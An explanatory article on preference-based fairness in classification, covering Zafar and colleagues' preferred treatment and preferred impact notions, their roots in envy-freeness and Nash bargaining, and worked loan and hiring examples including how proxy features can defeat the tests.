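# Preference-based fairness in classification: when each group prefers its own classifier, and how that is enforced in training

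## Classifiers, groups and the demand for equality

Preference-based fairness is a standard for judging automated decisions about people from different social groups. It comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which a program works out a decision rule from past cases. The standard addresses when it is fair for a bank or an employer to apply one rule to men and another to women, or a separate rule to each ethnic group. Older standards in the field require some form of equality, either the same rule for everybody or the same results.

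In 2017 Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors proposed testing instead whether each group, as a whole, would prefer the decisions it receives to the ones it could have had. Groups may fare unequally, as long as none would gain from the alternative. The idea draws on economics, where a division of goods is "envy-free" if nobody would rather have somebody else's share. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) credits Zafar and co-authors with the first preference-based notion of fairness for classifiers. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) still lists this notion alongside parity-based ones, though its own method is mostly parity-based.

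### A loan decision

Suppose a bank knows two things about each applicant: yearly income and yearly debt payments, both in thousands of dollars. These are the applicant's features, and the list of them is the feature vector, written $x$. The label $y$ is the fact the bank would like to know in advance: $y = +1$ if the applicant would repay the loan, $y = -1$ if not. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a score. With weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of −10, the score is

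$$\text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt payments} - 10.$$

Someone who earns 40 and pays 12 on debts scores 6, and the bank approves the loan. Someone who earns 40 and pays 18 scores −6, and the bank refuses.

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, including the constant, which acts as the weight on a feature that always equals 1. The score is $\theta^\top x$, and the bank approves when $\theta^\top x \ge 0$. On a graph with income along one axis and debt payments along the other, the applicants who score exactly zero lie on a straight line, the decision boundary. The score's magnitude grows with the applicant's distance from that line. The sensitive attribute $z$ records which group the applicant belongs to, by gender or race for instance.

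The bank and the applicants want different things. Papers in this field usually equate the bank's utility with accuracy, the share of applicants for whom the decision matches the label. This is a strong assumption, because it treats a default as costing the bank exactly as much as a good loan earns. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, use a more general measure in which an approved applicant who repays adds $1-c$ to the total and one who defaults subtracts $c$. Maximising accuracy is the special case $c = 0.5$. For a lender that loses most of the principal on a default, $c$ is far higher. At $c = 0.9$, one default cancels the gain from nine good loans, so the bank should approve only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying.

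Applicants want the loan. A group's benefit is therefore the fraction of its members who get one:

$$B_z(\theta) = \frac{\text{number in group } z \text{ with } \theta^\top x \ge 0}{\text{number in group } z}.$$

A conditional version looks only at people whose true label is positive:

$$B_z^{+}(\theta) = \frac{\text{number in group } z \text{ with } y=+1 \text{ and } \theta^\top x \ge 0}{\text{number in group } z \text{ with } y=+1}.$$

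The conditional version makes more sense where a loan to someone who cannot repay it does not benefit them. Both formulas can be applied to any set of weights, including weights the bank never uses on that group. Preferred treatment, one of the two tests from 2017, depends on this.

### How the bank finds its weights

The bank has records of past applicants whose outcomes it knows. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, describe the usual way to turn such records into a rule, called empirical risk minimisation. The bank picks a loss function, which puts a number on how bad each prediction was, averages it over the $n$ training examples, and chooses the weights with the lowest average:

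$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(\theta^\top x_i,\, y_i).$$

The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. This is very hard to minimise. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from some weights and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the loss fastest. But a small change in the weights usually moves no applicant across the boundary, so the number of errors stays the same. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to change the weights. Hardt and Recht note that the problem is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that no known algorithm of any kind solves every case in reasonable time.

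The error count is not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. When a smooth function is convex, any point where its slope is zero is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck somewhere worse. Convexity fails for the error count even with one weight $\theta$ and one applicant, who has $x = 1$ and would repay. The bank makes one error at $\theta = -3$ and none at $\theta = 1$. Convexity would require at most half an error at the midpoint, $\theta = -1$, but the bank still refuses the applicant there, so the count is 1.

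So in practice people minimise a convex surrogate loss, a convex function that stands in for the error count. Two common ones are

$$\text{logistic: } \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,\theta^\top x}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{hinge: } \max\left(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^\top x\right).$$

The logistic and hinge losses are both small when the score has the right sign and is well away from zero, and both grow as the score moves the wrong way. An applicant who would repay and scores 2 contributes 0.13 to the logistic loss and nothing to the hinge loss. At a score of −2, the logistic loss is 2.13 and the hinge loss is 3. At −10, they are about 10 and 11. The bank has made one error in each of the last two cases, but both surrogate losses are much larger in the second. Under hinge loss, one applicant whose score is wrong by 10 adds as much loss as ten applicants whose scores are wrong by 0.1, so training may shift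 the boundary to fit that one applicant at the expense of the other ten.

How much this matters depends on the data. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) gives guarantees on the error rate under the fairly mild assumption that some linear rule classifies most points correctly by a margin. It finds that hinge loss is essentially the best convex loss for minimizing that rate. Hardt and Recht say that outside such results, practitioners use surrogates heuristically and judge them by trial and error. Fairness conditions raise the same difficulty, because group benefit is also a count of people on one side of a decision boundary.

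### Equal treatment and equal results

Two demands for equality dominate the technical literature, which Lipton and colleagues call treatment parity and impact parity. They chose these names to distinguish the formulas from the legal ideas that inspired them. A classifier can satisfy a formula and still break the law. In US employment law, disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, including through a proxy such as a literacy test. Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice with an unjustified adverse effect on a protected class.

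The law is also changing. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Two organisations sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

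Treatment parity holds when decisions do not depend on group membership once the other features are fixed. Two applicants with the same income and debts, for example, get the same answer whatever their group. The simplest way to achieve it is to leave group membership $z$ out of the classifier. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this ineffective against discrimination because other features often reveal group membership. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which some function $g$ recovers the group from the other features $x$, so that $z = g(x)$. A bank can then rewrite any rule $f(x, z)$ that treats the groups differently as $f(x, g(x))$, which produces the same decisions without taking $z$ as an input.

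Impact parity holds when all groups have the same group benefit. Its two main forms correspond to the two versions of benefit:

- Demographic parity: $B_A(\theta) = B_B(\theta)$. Both groups get loans at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: $B_A^{+}(\theta) = B_B^{+}(\theta)$. Among people who would repay, both groups get loans at the same rate.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity largely because they thought demographic parity a poor guide to fairness. A bank can meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as in this invented case with 100 applicants in each group:

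| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay, approved | 45 | 25 |
| Would default | 50 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 5 | 25 |
| Approved in total | 50 | 50 |
| Group benefit | 50% | 50% |
| Conditional group benefit | 90% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds exactly, even though a creditworthy member of group A has a 90% chance of a loan and a creditworthy member of group B has only a 50% chance. No one has to intend this. Hardt and colleagues point out that it can happen naturally when the bank has little training data on one group.

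Their other complaint concerns accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and only 40 of 100 in group B, and that the bank can predict every outcome perfectly. Lending to those 100 people satisfies equal opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan. It violates demographic parity, because the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. To equalise the rates at 50%, the bank must turn away ten people in group A who would have repaid and lend to ten in group B who will default. Any other common rate also leads to at least 20 mistakes. Equal opportunity takes the labels as given, so it doesn't address whether the 40% figure is the product of past injustice.

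Treatment parity and impact parity also conflict. Some training methods try to achieve both by using group membership during training to even out the results, then withholding it from the finished classifier. Lipton and colleagues tested this approach on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on work experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. The method brought the two groups' hiring rates close together by giving weight to hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but differed between men and women. As a result, some short-haired women lost offers that an ordinary classifier would have given them, and some long-haired men gained offers that it would have denied them.

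The same authors prove that, for given approval rates in the two groups, a rule that does not use group membership is never more accurate than the best rule that does. The best rule estimates each person's probability of a positive label and applies a different cut-off to each group. Treating the groups differently therefore equalizes approval rates with the least loss of accuracy.

### One classifier for everyone, or one for each group

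Giving each group its own cut-off changes a common rule only slightly. A stronger reason to separate the groups is that the same feature can mean different things in each. A pooled classifier, trained on everyone and applied without using group membership, must use one weight per feature. Suppose frequent job changes signal trouble in the larger group of applicants but mostly reflect moves to better pay in the smaller group. The pooled classifier will count job changes against everyone, because that is right for most of the data.

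*Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme version in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. A positive value means a positive label in the majority and a negative label in the minority. The most accurate pooled linear classifier gets every member of the majority right and every member of the minority wrong. Adding group membership as a feature hardly helps, because the boundary can then shift between groups but the weight on the predictive feature is still shared. No such classifier does better than 50% on both groups at once.

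Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the largest gap, over all possible populations, between the loss of the best single classifier and the loss of the best set of separate ones. With error rate as the loss, they show that this gap is at least a quarter for both linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. These are worst cases, and the gap tends to be smaller on real data. On 47 public datasets, with the first two-valued feature used as a proxy for a sensitive attribute, separate training improved performance on many and worsened it much less often.

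Group-specific classifiers are the natural response. The bank trains weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and applies each set only to members of its own group. This gives up treatment parity, since two people with identical finances may get different decisions if they are in different groups. Some jurisdictions prohibit this for certain decisions, including hiring. A small group also supplies few training examples, and low average loss on a few examples is weak evidence of low loss on new applicants. Dwork and colleagues reduce this problem by also using data from the other groups. They acknowledge that group boundaries can be ambiguous, and that it is unclear how finely to subdivide people who belong to several groups.

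An earlier version of their work, *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017), contains something close to a preference test. They imagine members of a badly served group asking why the decision maker does not switch them to another classifier that is more accurate for them and approves just as many of them. A decision maker who applies a single linear rule to everyone may have no good answer.

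Separate rules remove that grievance but can create another, because a bank that may set a different boundary for each group could set a harsher one for the group it likes less. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and their method lets the designer penalise differences between the groups' results, which is a softer form of impact parity. Zafar and co-authors instead ask whether a group would get more loans under the other group's rule.

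## Preferred treatment: no group would gain from another group's classifier

Suppose the bank has trained weights $\theta_A$ for group A and $\theta_B$ for group B. To find out whether group A would do better under group B's weights, take the records of everyone in group A, compute each score with $\theta_B$ instead of $\theta_A$, and count the approvals. The people and their finances stay the same, and only the rule changes. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, call a set of group-specific classifiers a preferred treatment classifier if no group would gain from such a switch:

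$$B_z(\theta_z) \ge B_z(\theta_{z'}) \quad \text{for all groups } z, z'.$$

For two groups, preferred treatment requires two inequalities, $B_A(\theta_A) \ge B_A(\theta_B)$ and $B_B(\theta_B) \ge B_B(\theta_A)$. For five groups, it requires twenty. A group envies another if it would benefit strictly more from the other group's classifier than from its own, so a tie satisfies the condition.

Each inequality compares a single group's benefits under the two classifiers, whereas impact parity compares the two groups' benefits with each other, requiring $B_A(\theta_A) = B_B(\theta_B)$.

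In an invented example, a bank lends to women who have feature 1 and to men who have feature 2. Of 100 women, 50 have feature 1 and 40 have feature 2. Of 100 men, 20 have feature 1 and 40 have feature 2.

| | Loans under the women's rule | Loans under the men's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 50 | 40 |
| 100 men | 20 | 40 |

Preferred treatment compares the number of loans each group gets under its own classifier with the number it would get under the other group's. Women get 50 loans and would get 40 under the men's classifier. Men get 40 and would get 20 under the women's classifier. Neither group would gain from switching, so preferred treatment holds even though women's acceptance rate is 50% and men's is 40%.

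Now suppose 60 of the women have feature 2 and nothing else changes. The bank makes the same decisions as before, but women would get 60 loans under the men's rule, so they envy men.

If feature 1 predicts women's repayment perfectly, the 50 women who get loans under their own rule all repay, and the 50 who don't would all have defaulted. The men's rule would approve at least ten women who default. If feature 2 has nothing to do with repayment among women, the men's rule would be wrong about half of them, approving 30 who default and refusing 20 who would repay. Women as a group would still prefer the men's rule, because $B_z$ counts a loan as a benefit whether or not the borrower can repay it.

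The result is the opposite under the conditional version of benefit, $B_z^{+}$. All 50 women who would repay already get loans, so their conditional benefit is 100% and no other rule can raise it. More generally, a group whose classifier makes no mistakes can never gain conditional benefit from another group's classifier. Zafar and colleagues allow either measure in the definition but use the unconditional one in their training method, so a perfectly accurate set of classifiers can fail the test they enforce.

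The bank could end the women's envy by lending to ten more women or by making the men's rule stricter. Suppose half of the people with feature 2, in both groups, also have a third feature, and the bank starts requiring men to have both. Men's loans fall from 40 to 20, which is what they would get under the women's rule, so men don't envy women. Women would get 30 loans under the new men's rule, fewer than the 50 they get now, so they no longer envy men. The classifiers now satisfy preferred treatment, although twenty men have lost their loans and no woman has gained one.

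### From shares of goods to decision rules

The economist Duncan Foley proposed the original test in 1967, for dividing goods among people. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, quotes his instruction: "Ask each person to imagine changing places with every other". If nobody wants to change, the division is equitable. Tinbergen had already described the idea in 1953 and credited conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest, according to Thomson's (2007) survey, *Fair Allocation Rules*.

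Splitting everything equally always passes Foley's test, because nobody can prefer a share identical to their own. But it can be wasteful. If one person drinks only tea and the other only coffee, and each gets half of both, they will want to trade. In 1974 Hal Varian called a division "fair" only if it was both envy-free and efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025), in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, report that he thought even this a minimal requirement. Berliant, Thomson and Dunz (1992), in *On the fair division of a heterogeneous commodity*, extended the theory to goods such as land, whose parts differ.

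Economists like the test partly because each person only has to rank the shares by their own preferences, so no one has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Velez adds that the test captures equal opportunity, because if everyone would pick their own share from the full list, the result is the same as if everyone had chosen from that list. This reasoning applies fairly well to the bank. Preferred treatment holds exactly when each group could pick its own rule from the rules in use without giving up any approvals, although the bank still decides what those rules are.

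In Zafar and colleagues' version of envy-freeness, the "person" is a group and the "good" it holds is a classifier. Two groups can then have very different approval rates without envy, since the classifier that approves most of one group may approve hardly anyone in the other. If the good were instead the approval rate, the group with the lower rate would envy the other, because every group wants a higher rate. Envy-freeness would then require equal rates, which is demographic parity.

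In economics, unequal shares can be free of envy because people have different tastes. Here all groups want approvals but differ in their features. This difference affects how the test handles inequality that predates the bank's decisions. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues argue that Varian's test is unsuitable when people start with unequal resources. In a market, someone with less to trade will envy a person with the same tastes and more to trade, so the test can rule out ordinary market outcomes. They would count envy as justified only between people who started with the same resources.

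Preferred treatment avoids that problem. When women compare their rule with the men's, they keep their own incomes and debts and swap only the weights. The drawback is that if a group is refused more often because it is poorer, its treatment still counts as fair under this test unless the other group's rule would approve more of the poorer group's members.

Loans also differ from land in that one person can receive more without another receiving less. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) points out that outcomes in classification are usually non-excludable. A company can offer Bob the same credit card as Alice without taking hers away. This makes envy easier to remove than in a division of land. Some decisions, however, involve a fixed number of places. Suppose an employer with 90 vacancies hires 50 women and 40 men, and the men's rule would admit 60 women.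 The employer could not apply that rule to women without hiring fewer men. The formula does not account for the limit on vacancies, so women would envy men over a result that the employer could not deliver.

Economists had also defined envy between groups. In the version Thomson describes, one group envies another if it could take over the other's goods, adjusted for the sizes of the groups, and share them out so that at least one of its members gained and none lost. Preferred treatment only counts approvals. In the table above, if no woman has both features, 50 women would lose their loans under the men's rule and 40 others would get one, so women as a group don't envy men even though 40 of them would gain. Balcan and colleagues call preferred treatment "fundamentally different" from envy-freeness and object to group-level tests because they can be patently unfair to individuals. *Algorithmic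 Fairness with Feedback* (2023) applies a no-envy condition person by person.

Economists have criticised the original test too. In *Absence of envy does not imply fairness*, Holcombe rejects it as a definition of fairness because it depends only on the outcome. Preferred treatment also depends only on the decisions that the rules would produce, not on how or why the bank chose its features.

An early survey, *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017), adds that deciding whether a division exists that is both efficient and free of envy can be computationally very hard, and suggests limiting such tests to settings where one is easy to find. I think this objection doesn't apply to preferred treatment on its own, because classifiers that satisfy it are trivial to find.

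### What passes the test

Any pooled classifier satisfies preferred treatment, because no group has a different classifier to switch to. If the bank uses the same weights $\theta$ for everyone, then $\theta_z = \theta_{z'} = \theta$, and both sides of every inequality equal $B_z(\theta)$.

It follows that preferred treatment never forces the bank to accept lower accuracy than treatment parity does. Every pooled classifier is also a permissible set of group-specific classifiers, one in which all the weights happen to match. The bank therefore chooses from a larger collection under preferred treatment, and the best member of a larger collection is at least as good as the best member of a smaller one:

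$$\text{best pooled} \;\le\; \text{best under preferred treatment} \;\le\; \text{best separate, with no constraint}.$$

The right-hand inequality holds for the same reason, since preferred treatment excludes some sets of separate classifiers, such as the accurate one that women envied. Both inequalities concern the best classifiers that exist, which training may not find, and Zafar and colleagues claim the advantage only "in theory".

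The gain can be large. Zafar and colleagues imagine 300 men and 300 women, with positive labels for 100 of the men and 200 of the women. One feature separates positive from negative labels among women, and a different feature does so among men. In a shortened version of the paper, Zafar and colleagues give the resulting figures:

| | Accuracy | Men's benefit | Women's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pooled linear classifier | 83% | 0% | 67% |
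| Separate classifiers | 100% | 33% | 67% |

The pooled classifier relies on the feature that works for women and rejects every man, so it misclassifies 100 of the 600 people. The separate classifiers make no mistakes, and each group would receive fewer approvals under the other's rule. Compared with the pooled classifier, the separate ones approve more men and no fewer women.

Yet the pooled classifier also satisfies preferred treatment. Men get nothing from it, but they would get nothing from the women's classifier either, because both groups have the same one. The bank's only reason to prefer the separate classifiers is that they are more accurate.

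Large gaps in benefit can remain even when the groups' classifiers differ. In a simulation with 20,000 data points, Zafar and colleagues trained classifiers that gave one group a benefit of 0.20 and the other 0.84. With the classifiers swapped, the first group would have received 0.17 and the second 0.83. Swapping would change either group's benefit by at most three percentage points, compared with a gap of 64 points between the groups, so almost all of the gap came from the groups' different features. Preferred treatment does not distinguish between feature differences that reflect merit, luck or past injustice.

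Refusing everybody also satisfies preferred treatment, since every group's benefit is then zero, and so does approving everybody. Both policies satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity as well. Equal division is the analogous case in economics, since it leaves nobody envious but can be inefficient. Varian therefore required efficiency as well as the absence of envy, and Zafar and colleagues similarly look for the most accurate classifiers among those that satisfy preferred treatment.

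Accuracy is a weak safeguard when one label is rare. In New York police records of street stops, about 97% of cases had the label that Zafar and colleagues treated as positive. A classifier trained on these records gave everybody a positive decision and was 97% accurate, so the researchers had to balance the two labels before they could make a meaningful comparison.

### A pooled rule with a stand-in for sex

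A bank that openly sets a harsher boundary for one group violates preferred treatment. Suppose both groups' rules use the same score, but women need ten more points than men. Every woman who passes the women's rule would also pass the men's, and so would any woman who misses by fewer than ten points. If there are any women in that gap, women as a group would gain from the men's rule. The test is also fairly easy to carry out, because an auditor who has the applicants' features and both sets of weights can compute the unconditional benefits without knowing who repaid. The conditional version is harder to check, because a bank seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

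A bank can pass this test by hiding its harsher treatment of one group inside a rule that it applies to everyone. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, raised this problem when assessing the paper. A classifier that doesn't use recorded sex can still infer sex from height, weight, a photograph or anatomy. The reviewer gave the example of a medical model that never recommends cancer treatment for people with male reproductive organs. Such a model might count as fair to both sexes because it never uses the patient's recorded sex.

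Suppose a feature matches sex for 98% of men and 98% of women. One bank approves all men and refuses all women. Another bank has never recorded anyone's sex, and approves exactly the applicants who have the feature value typical of men.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Women approved under the men's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that uses sex | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Bank that uses the stand-in | 98 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

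The two banks make the same decision about 196 of the 200 applicants, but women's envy of men is the highest the measure allows at the first bank and zero at the second.

With a perfect stand-in, even those four differences disappear. The rewriting that Lipton and colleagues describe then turns any set of separate rules into a pooled rule that makes the same decisions. Every pooled rule satisfies preferred treatment, so every set of classifiers that fails the test has an equivalent that passes.

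The bank can also satisfy preferred treatment without merging its rules. In the case where 60 women have feature 2 and envy the men's rule, it can add a condition to that rule that refuses anyone whose stand-in feature has the value typical of women. In a linear classifier this takes only a large negative weight. If the stand-in is perfect, the condition changes no decisions, because the bank applies the men's rule only to men and no man has that value. But no woman would now pass the men's rule, so the envy is gone. With the 98% stand-in, and assuming it is unrelated to feature 2 within each sex, about one man would lose his loan, and the number of women who would pass the men's rule would fall from 60 to about one. Because the condition reduces accuracy little or not at all, a training procedure that maximises accuracy subject to preferred treatment could arrive at it without anyone intending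 to evade the test.

How often this matters depends on how well the other features predict group membership. Lipton and colleagues think that perfect proxies are unlikely in practice but partial ones are common. They also warn that the kind of training that gave weight to hair length gives practitioners a reason to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. Preferred treatment creates a similar incentive, because such features make it easier to write a rule that the other group would fail.

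Preferred treatment rules out a benefit from presenting the same record under a different group label. This is closer to how Zafar and colleagues put it than another NIPS reviewer's summary, which was that no group would prefer, counterfactually, to be in another group. The stand-in case shows the error in that summary. If a woman had been a man, her height and medical history would probably have been different too, but the formula changes only the rule that applies to her and leaves every feature as it was.

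Treatment parity also fails to detect the stand-in, and so does preferred treatment, because it accepts every rule that satisfies treatment parity. Detecting the stand-in requires examining the features or comparing the groups' results. Demographic parity would reject the second bank's rule because the approval rates are 98% and 2%. Zafar and colleagues account for results in their other notion, preferred impact, which requires each group to receive at least the benefits it would have under enforced equality.

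## Preferred impact: no group gets less than under enforced equality

The bank that used a stand-in for sex approved 98 of 100 men and 2 of 100 women. Suppose it would approve 50 of each if required to approve both sexes at the same rate. Women could then object that enforced equality would get them 48 more loans, even though they do not envy men in the sense of preferred treatment. Preferred impact accounts for this objection by comparing each group's benefit with what the group would get from a classifier that satisfies impact parity.

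That classifier is the parity baseline, written $\theta'$. It can be a single pooled classifier or a set of group-specific ones. Zafar and colleagues say that classifiers offer preferred impact over the baseline if

$$B_z(\theta_z) \ge B_z(\theta'_z) \quad \text{for every group } z.$$

Because the baseline satisfies impact parity, the right-hand side is the same number, $b$, for every group. Preferred impact therefore sets a floor of $b$ on every group's benefit, and some groups may exceed it by more than others. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar constraint, which caps the harm to each group. If the harm is the share of people refused, a cap of 65% is the same as a floor of 35% on the share accepted. People agree on this cap directly, whereas Zafar and colleagues take the floor from the baseline classifier.

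Suppose a bank estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and the estimates are equally reliable in two groups of 100. The most accurate policy approves everyone above 50%, which gives loans to 20 people in group A and 50 in group B. The parity baseline lowers the cut-off for group A and raises it for group B until each group gets 35 loans.

| | Group A | Group B | Total loans |
|---|---|---|---|
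| Most accurate policy | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Parity baseline | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| A result that preferred impact permits | 35 | 50 | 85 |

The permitted result gives group A 15 more loans than the most accurate policy does, and group B 15 more than the baseline does. In each comparison, the other group loses none. The bank still loses some accuracy, because the extra loans in group A go to people who will probably default. But it no longer refuses 15 people in group B who would probably repay, a practice that *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises as "levelling down".

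The bank could approve only 36 people in group B and still satisfy preferred impact. It approves 50 because that is more accurate.

The baseline always offers preferred impact over itself, since the two sides of each inequality are then equal. The bank can therefore always fall back on the baseline, and the best classifiers that satisfy the condition are at least as accurate:

$$\text{accuracy of the baseline} \;\le\; \text{best accuracy under preferred impact}.$$

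Zafar and colleagues write that every system with impact parity also satisfies preferred impact. That is true only when each system serves as its own baseline. If the baseline approves 35% of each group, a classifier that approves 20% of each has impact parity but not preferred impact. For the same reason, the most accurate classifier that meets the 35% floor is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the chosen baseline, but a different parity classifier might be more accurate still.

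### Choosing the baseline

The definition accepts any classifier with impact parity as the baseline, and there are usually many. In the lending example, the bank can equalise the two groups' approval rates at any level from 0% to 100% by adjusting the cut-offs, and each level sets a different floor. Beyond the first 20 people in group A and the first 50 in group B, each loan is more likely than not to be a mistake, so the bank will raise a group's approval rate only as far as the floor requires.

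| Approval rate in the baseline | Most accurate permitted result for A | Most accurate permitted result for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 35% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the baseline rejects everyone, every classifier satisfies the condition. In this example, any baseline acceptance rate up to 20% also leaves the bank unconstrained, since its preferred policy already satisfies the condition. A baseline that accepts everyone forces the bank to accept everyone too. Such a baseline arose with the unbalanced New York police data, where a classifier achieved perfect impact parity by giving everybody a positive decision. No classifier that gave anyone a negative decision could offer preferred impact over it.

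The bank never has to use the baseline on real applicants, so if it can choose freely, it can pick one that approves almost nobody and carry on lending as before. The baseline therefore has to be set by an outside rule. An obvious rule is to use the most accurate parity classifier, but even this doesn't always determine a single baseline.

In Zafar and colleagues' example of 300 men and 300 women, separate classifiers make no mistakes and approve 33% of men and 67% of women. Zafar's doctoral thesis, *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), reports that the best pooled classifier with impact parity approves 22% of each group and is 72% accurate. The separate classifiers are therefore better for men, for women and for the decision maker. The 2017 paper calls such a case a "tragedy of impact parity".

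But the 22% baseline is low because it must use one linear rule for everyone. A baseline with a separate rule for each group can approve 50% of both. It wrongly approves 50 men and wrongly refuses 50 women, so it is 83% accurate. The perfect classifiers fail preferred impact against this better baseline, because men's approval rate would fall from 50% to 33%. Any common rate between one third and two thirds also leads to exactly 100 mistakes, so accuracy can't be used to choose a baseline in this range. Within it, the perfect classifiers pass only if the common rate is one third.

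The conditional version of benefit avoids this difficulty here, because perfect classifiers already give both groups the maximum.

### The comparison with bargaining

Zafar and colleagues took the idea of a guaranteed minimum from the economics of bargaining. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) is about two people who can cooperate in several ways that benefit both. In one example, Bill and Jack each own a few objects and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigns the objects, Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5.

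Nash measured these gains from the outcome in which the two do not cooperate, which later writers call the disagreement point or status quo. He set out conditions for a fair bargain, including that no other available bargain would be better for both people and that equally placed bargainers gain equally. He proved that the bargain meeting these conditions is the one with the largest product of gains, here $12 \times 5 = 60$.

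In Zafar and colleagues' analogy, the groups are the bargainers, favourable decisions are the goods and the parity baseline is the disagreement point. Preferred impact requires only that no group ends up below that point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls this individual rationality and notes that it neither implies nor follows from Pareto optimality, which requires that no one can gain without someone else losing. In the lending example, approving 35% of both groups satisfies preferred impact, although approving 50% of group B would be better for that group and no worse for group A. Zafar and colleagues write that the benefits under preferred impact "Pareto-dominate" those of the baseline, but Pareto dominance requires at least one group to be strictly better off, and their formula also holds when every group only matches the baseline.

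A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the groups have nothing to bargain over if the bank can make any number of loans and use a separate classifier for each group. One group's approval rate then places no limit on the other's, and both groups would be happiest if the bank approved everyone. The conflict is between the applicants and the bank, which is not one of the bargainers. The baseline is also an odd disagreement point. If talks failed, Bill and Jack would keep their own things. If nobody enforced fairness on the bank, it would approve 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so parity at 35% is the fallback only if a regulator or the bank itself makes it so.

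*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* states the condition without requiring the baseline classifier to satisfy parity. The bank's current classifier could then be the baseline, which is closer to Nash's idea of no cooperation. But group A would be entitled to only 20%, so the condition would protect existing inequality instead of correcting it. Any benefit that preferred impact gives a disadvantaged group comes from requiring parity in the baseline.

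Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, observe that Zafar and colleagues drew on bargaining without turning fair learning into a bargaining problem. Their own method does so for groups that must share one predictor, where better predictions for one group can mean worse ones for another. For each group, they work out what fraction of the possible improvement over a baseline the predictor achieves:

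$$\text{fraction achieved} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{shared}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{best}}}.$$

Each $L$ is the group's average prediction loss under the baseline, the shared predictor, or the best predictor for that group alone. The chosen predictor makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. If the baseline is an available predictor, every fraction is at least zero, so no group does worse than under the baseline. In an experiment predicting income from age in North Dakota, white and non-white workers each got 57% of the possible improvement. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best predictor instead gave non-white workers 82% but left white workers worse off than under the baseline.

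Han and colleagues also argue that the baseline should be fixed before bargaining begins and should usually be trivial, such as predicting the average for everyone. They consider a predictor that already compromises between groups generally unsuitable, which seems to rule out a trained parity classifier. One reason is that the fraction above would lose its meaning, but preferred impact uses no such fraction. The other is that a group already satisfied with the compromise has no incentive to bargain. This does apply to group A, which gets 35% under both the baseline and the result the bank would choose.

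### When the number of places is fixed

Many decisions allocate something in limited supply. Goethals and colleagues list university places, hospital capacity and job vacancies, and add that even a bank can lend only so much in a given period. Once the limit is reached, one group can gain only if another loses.

Take the employer with 90 vacancies, and suppose it would hire 50 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. A parity baseline that fills every vacancy hires 45 of each. The employer's preferred result fails preferred impact because men get five fewer jobs than under the baseline. Any other departure from 45 and 45 fails too. To see this in general, let the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, let the baseline fill all $N$ places at a common rate $b$, and let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the rates under any other classifiers that satisfy preferred impact. Since $n_A b_A + n_B b_B \le N = n_A b + n_B b$,

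$$n_A(b_A - b) + n_B(b_B - b) \le 0.$$

Preferred impact makes both terms on the left at least zero, so both must equal zero, and $b_A = b_B = b$.

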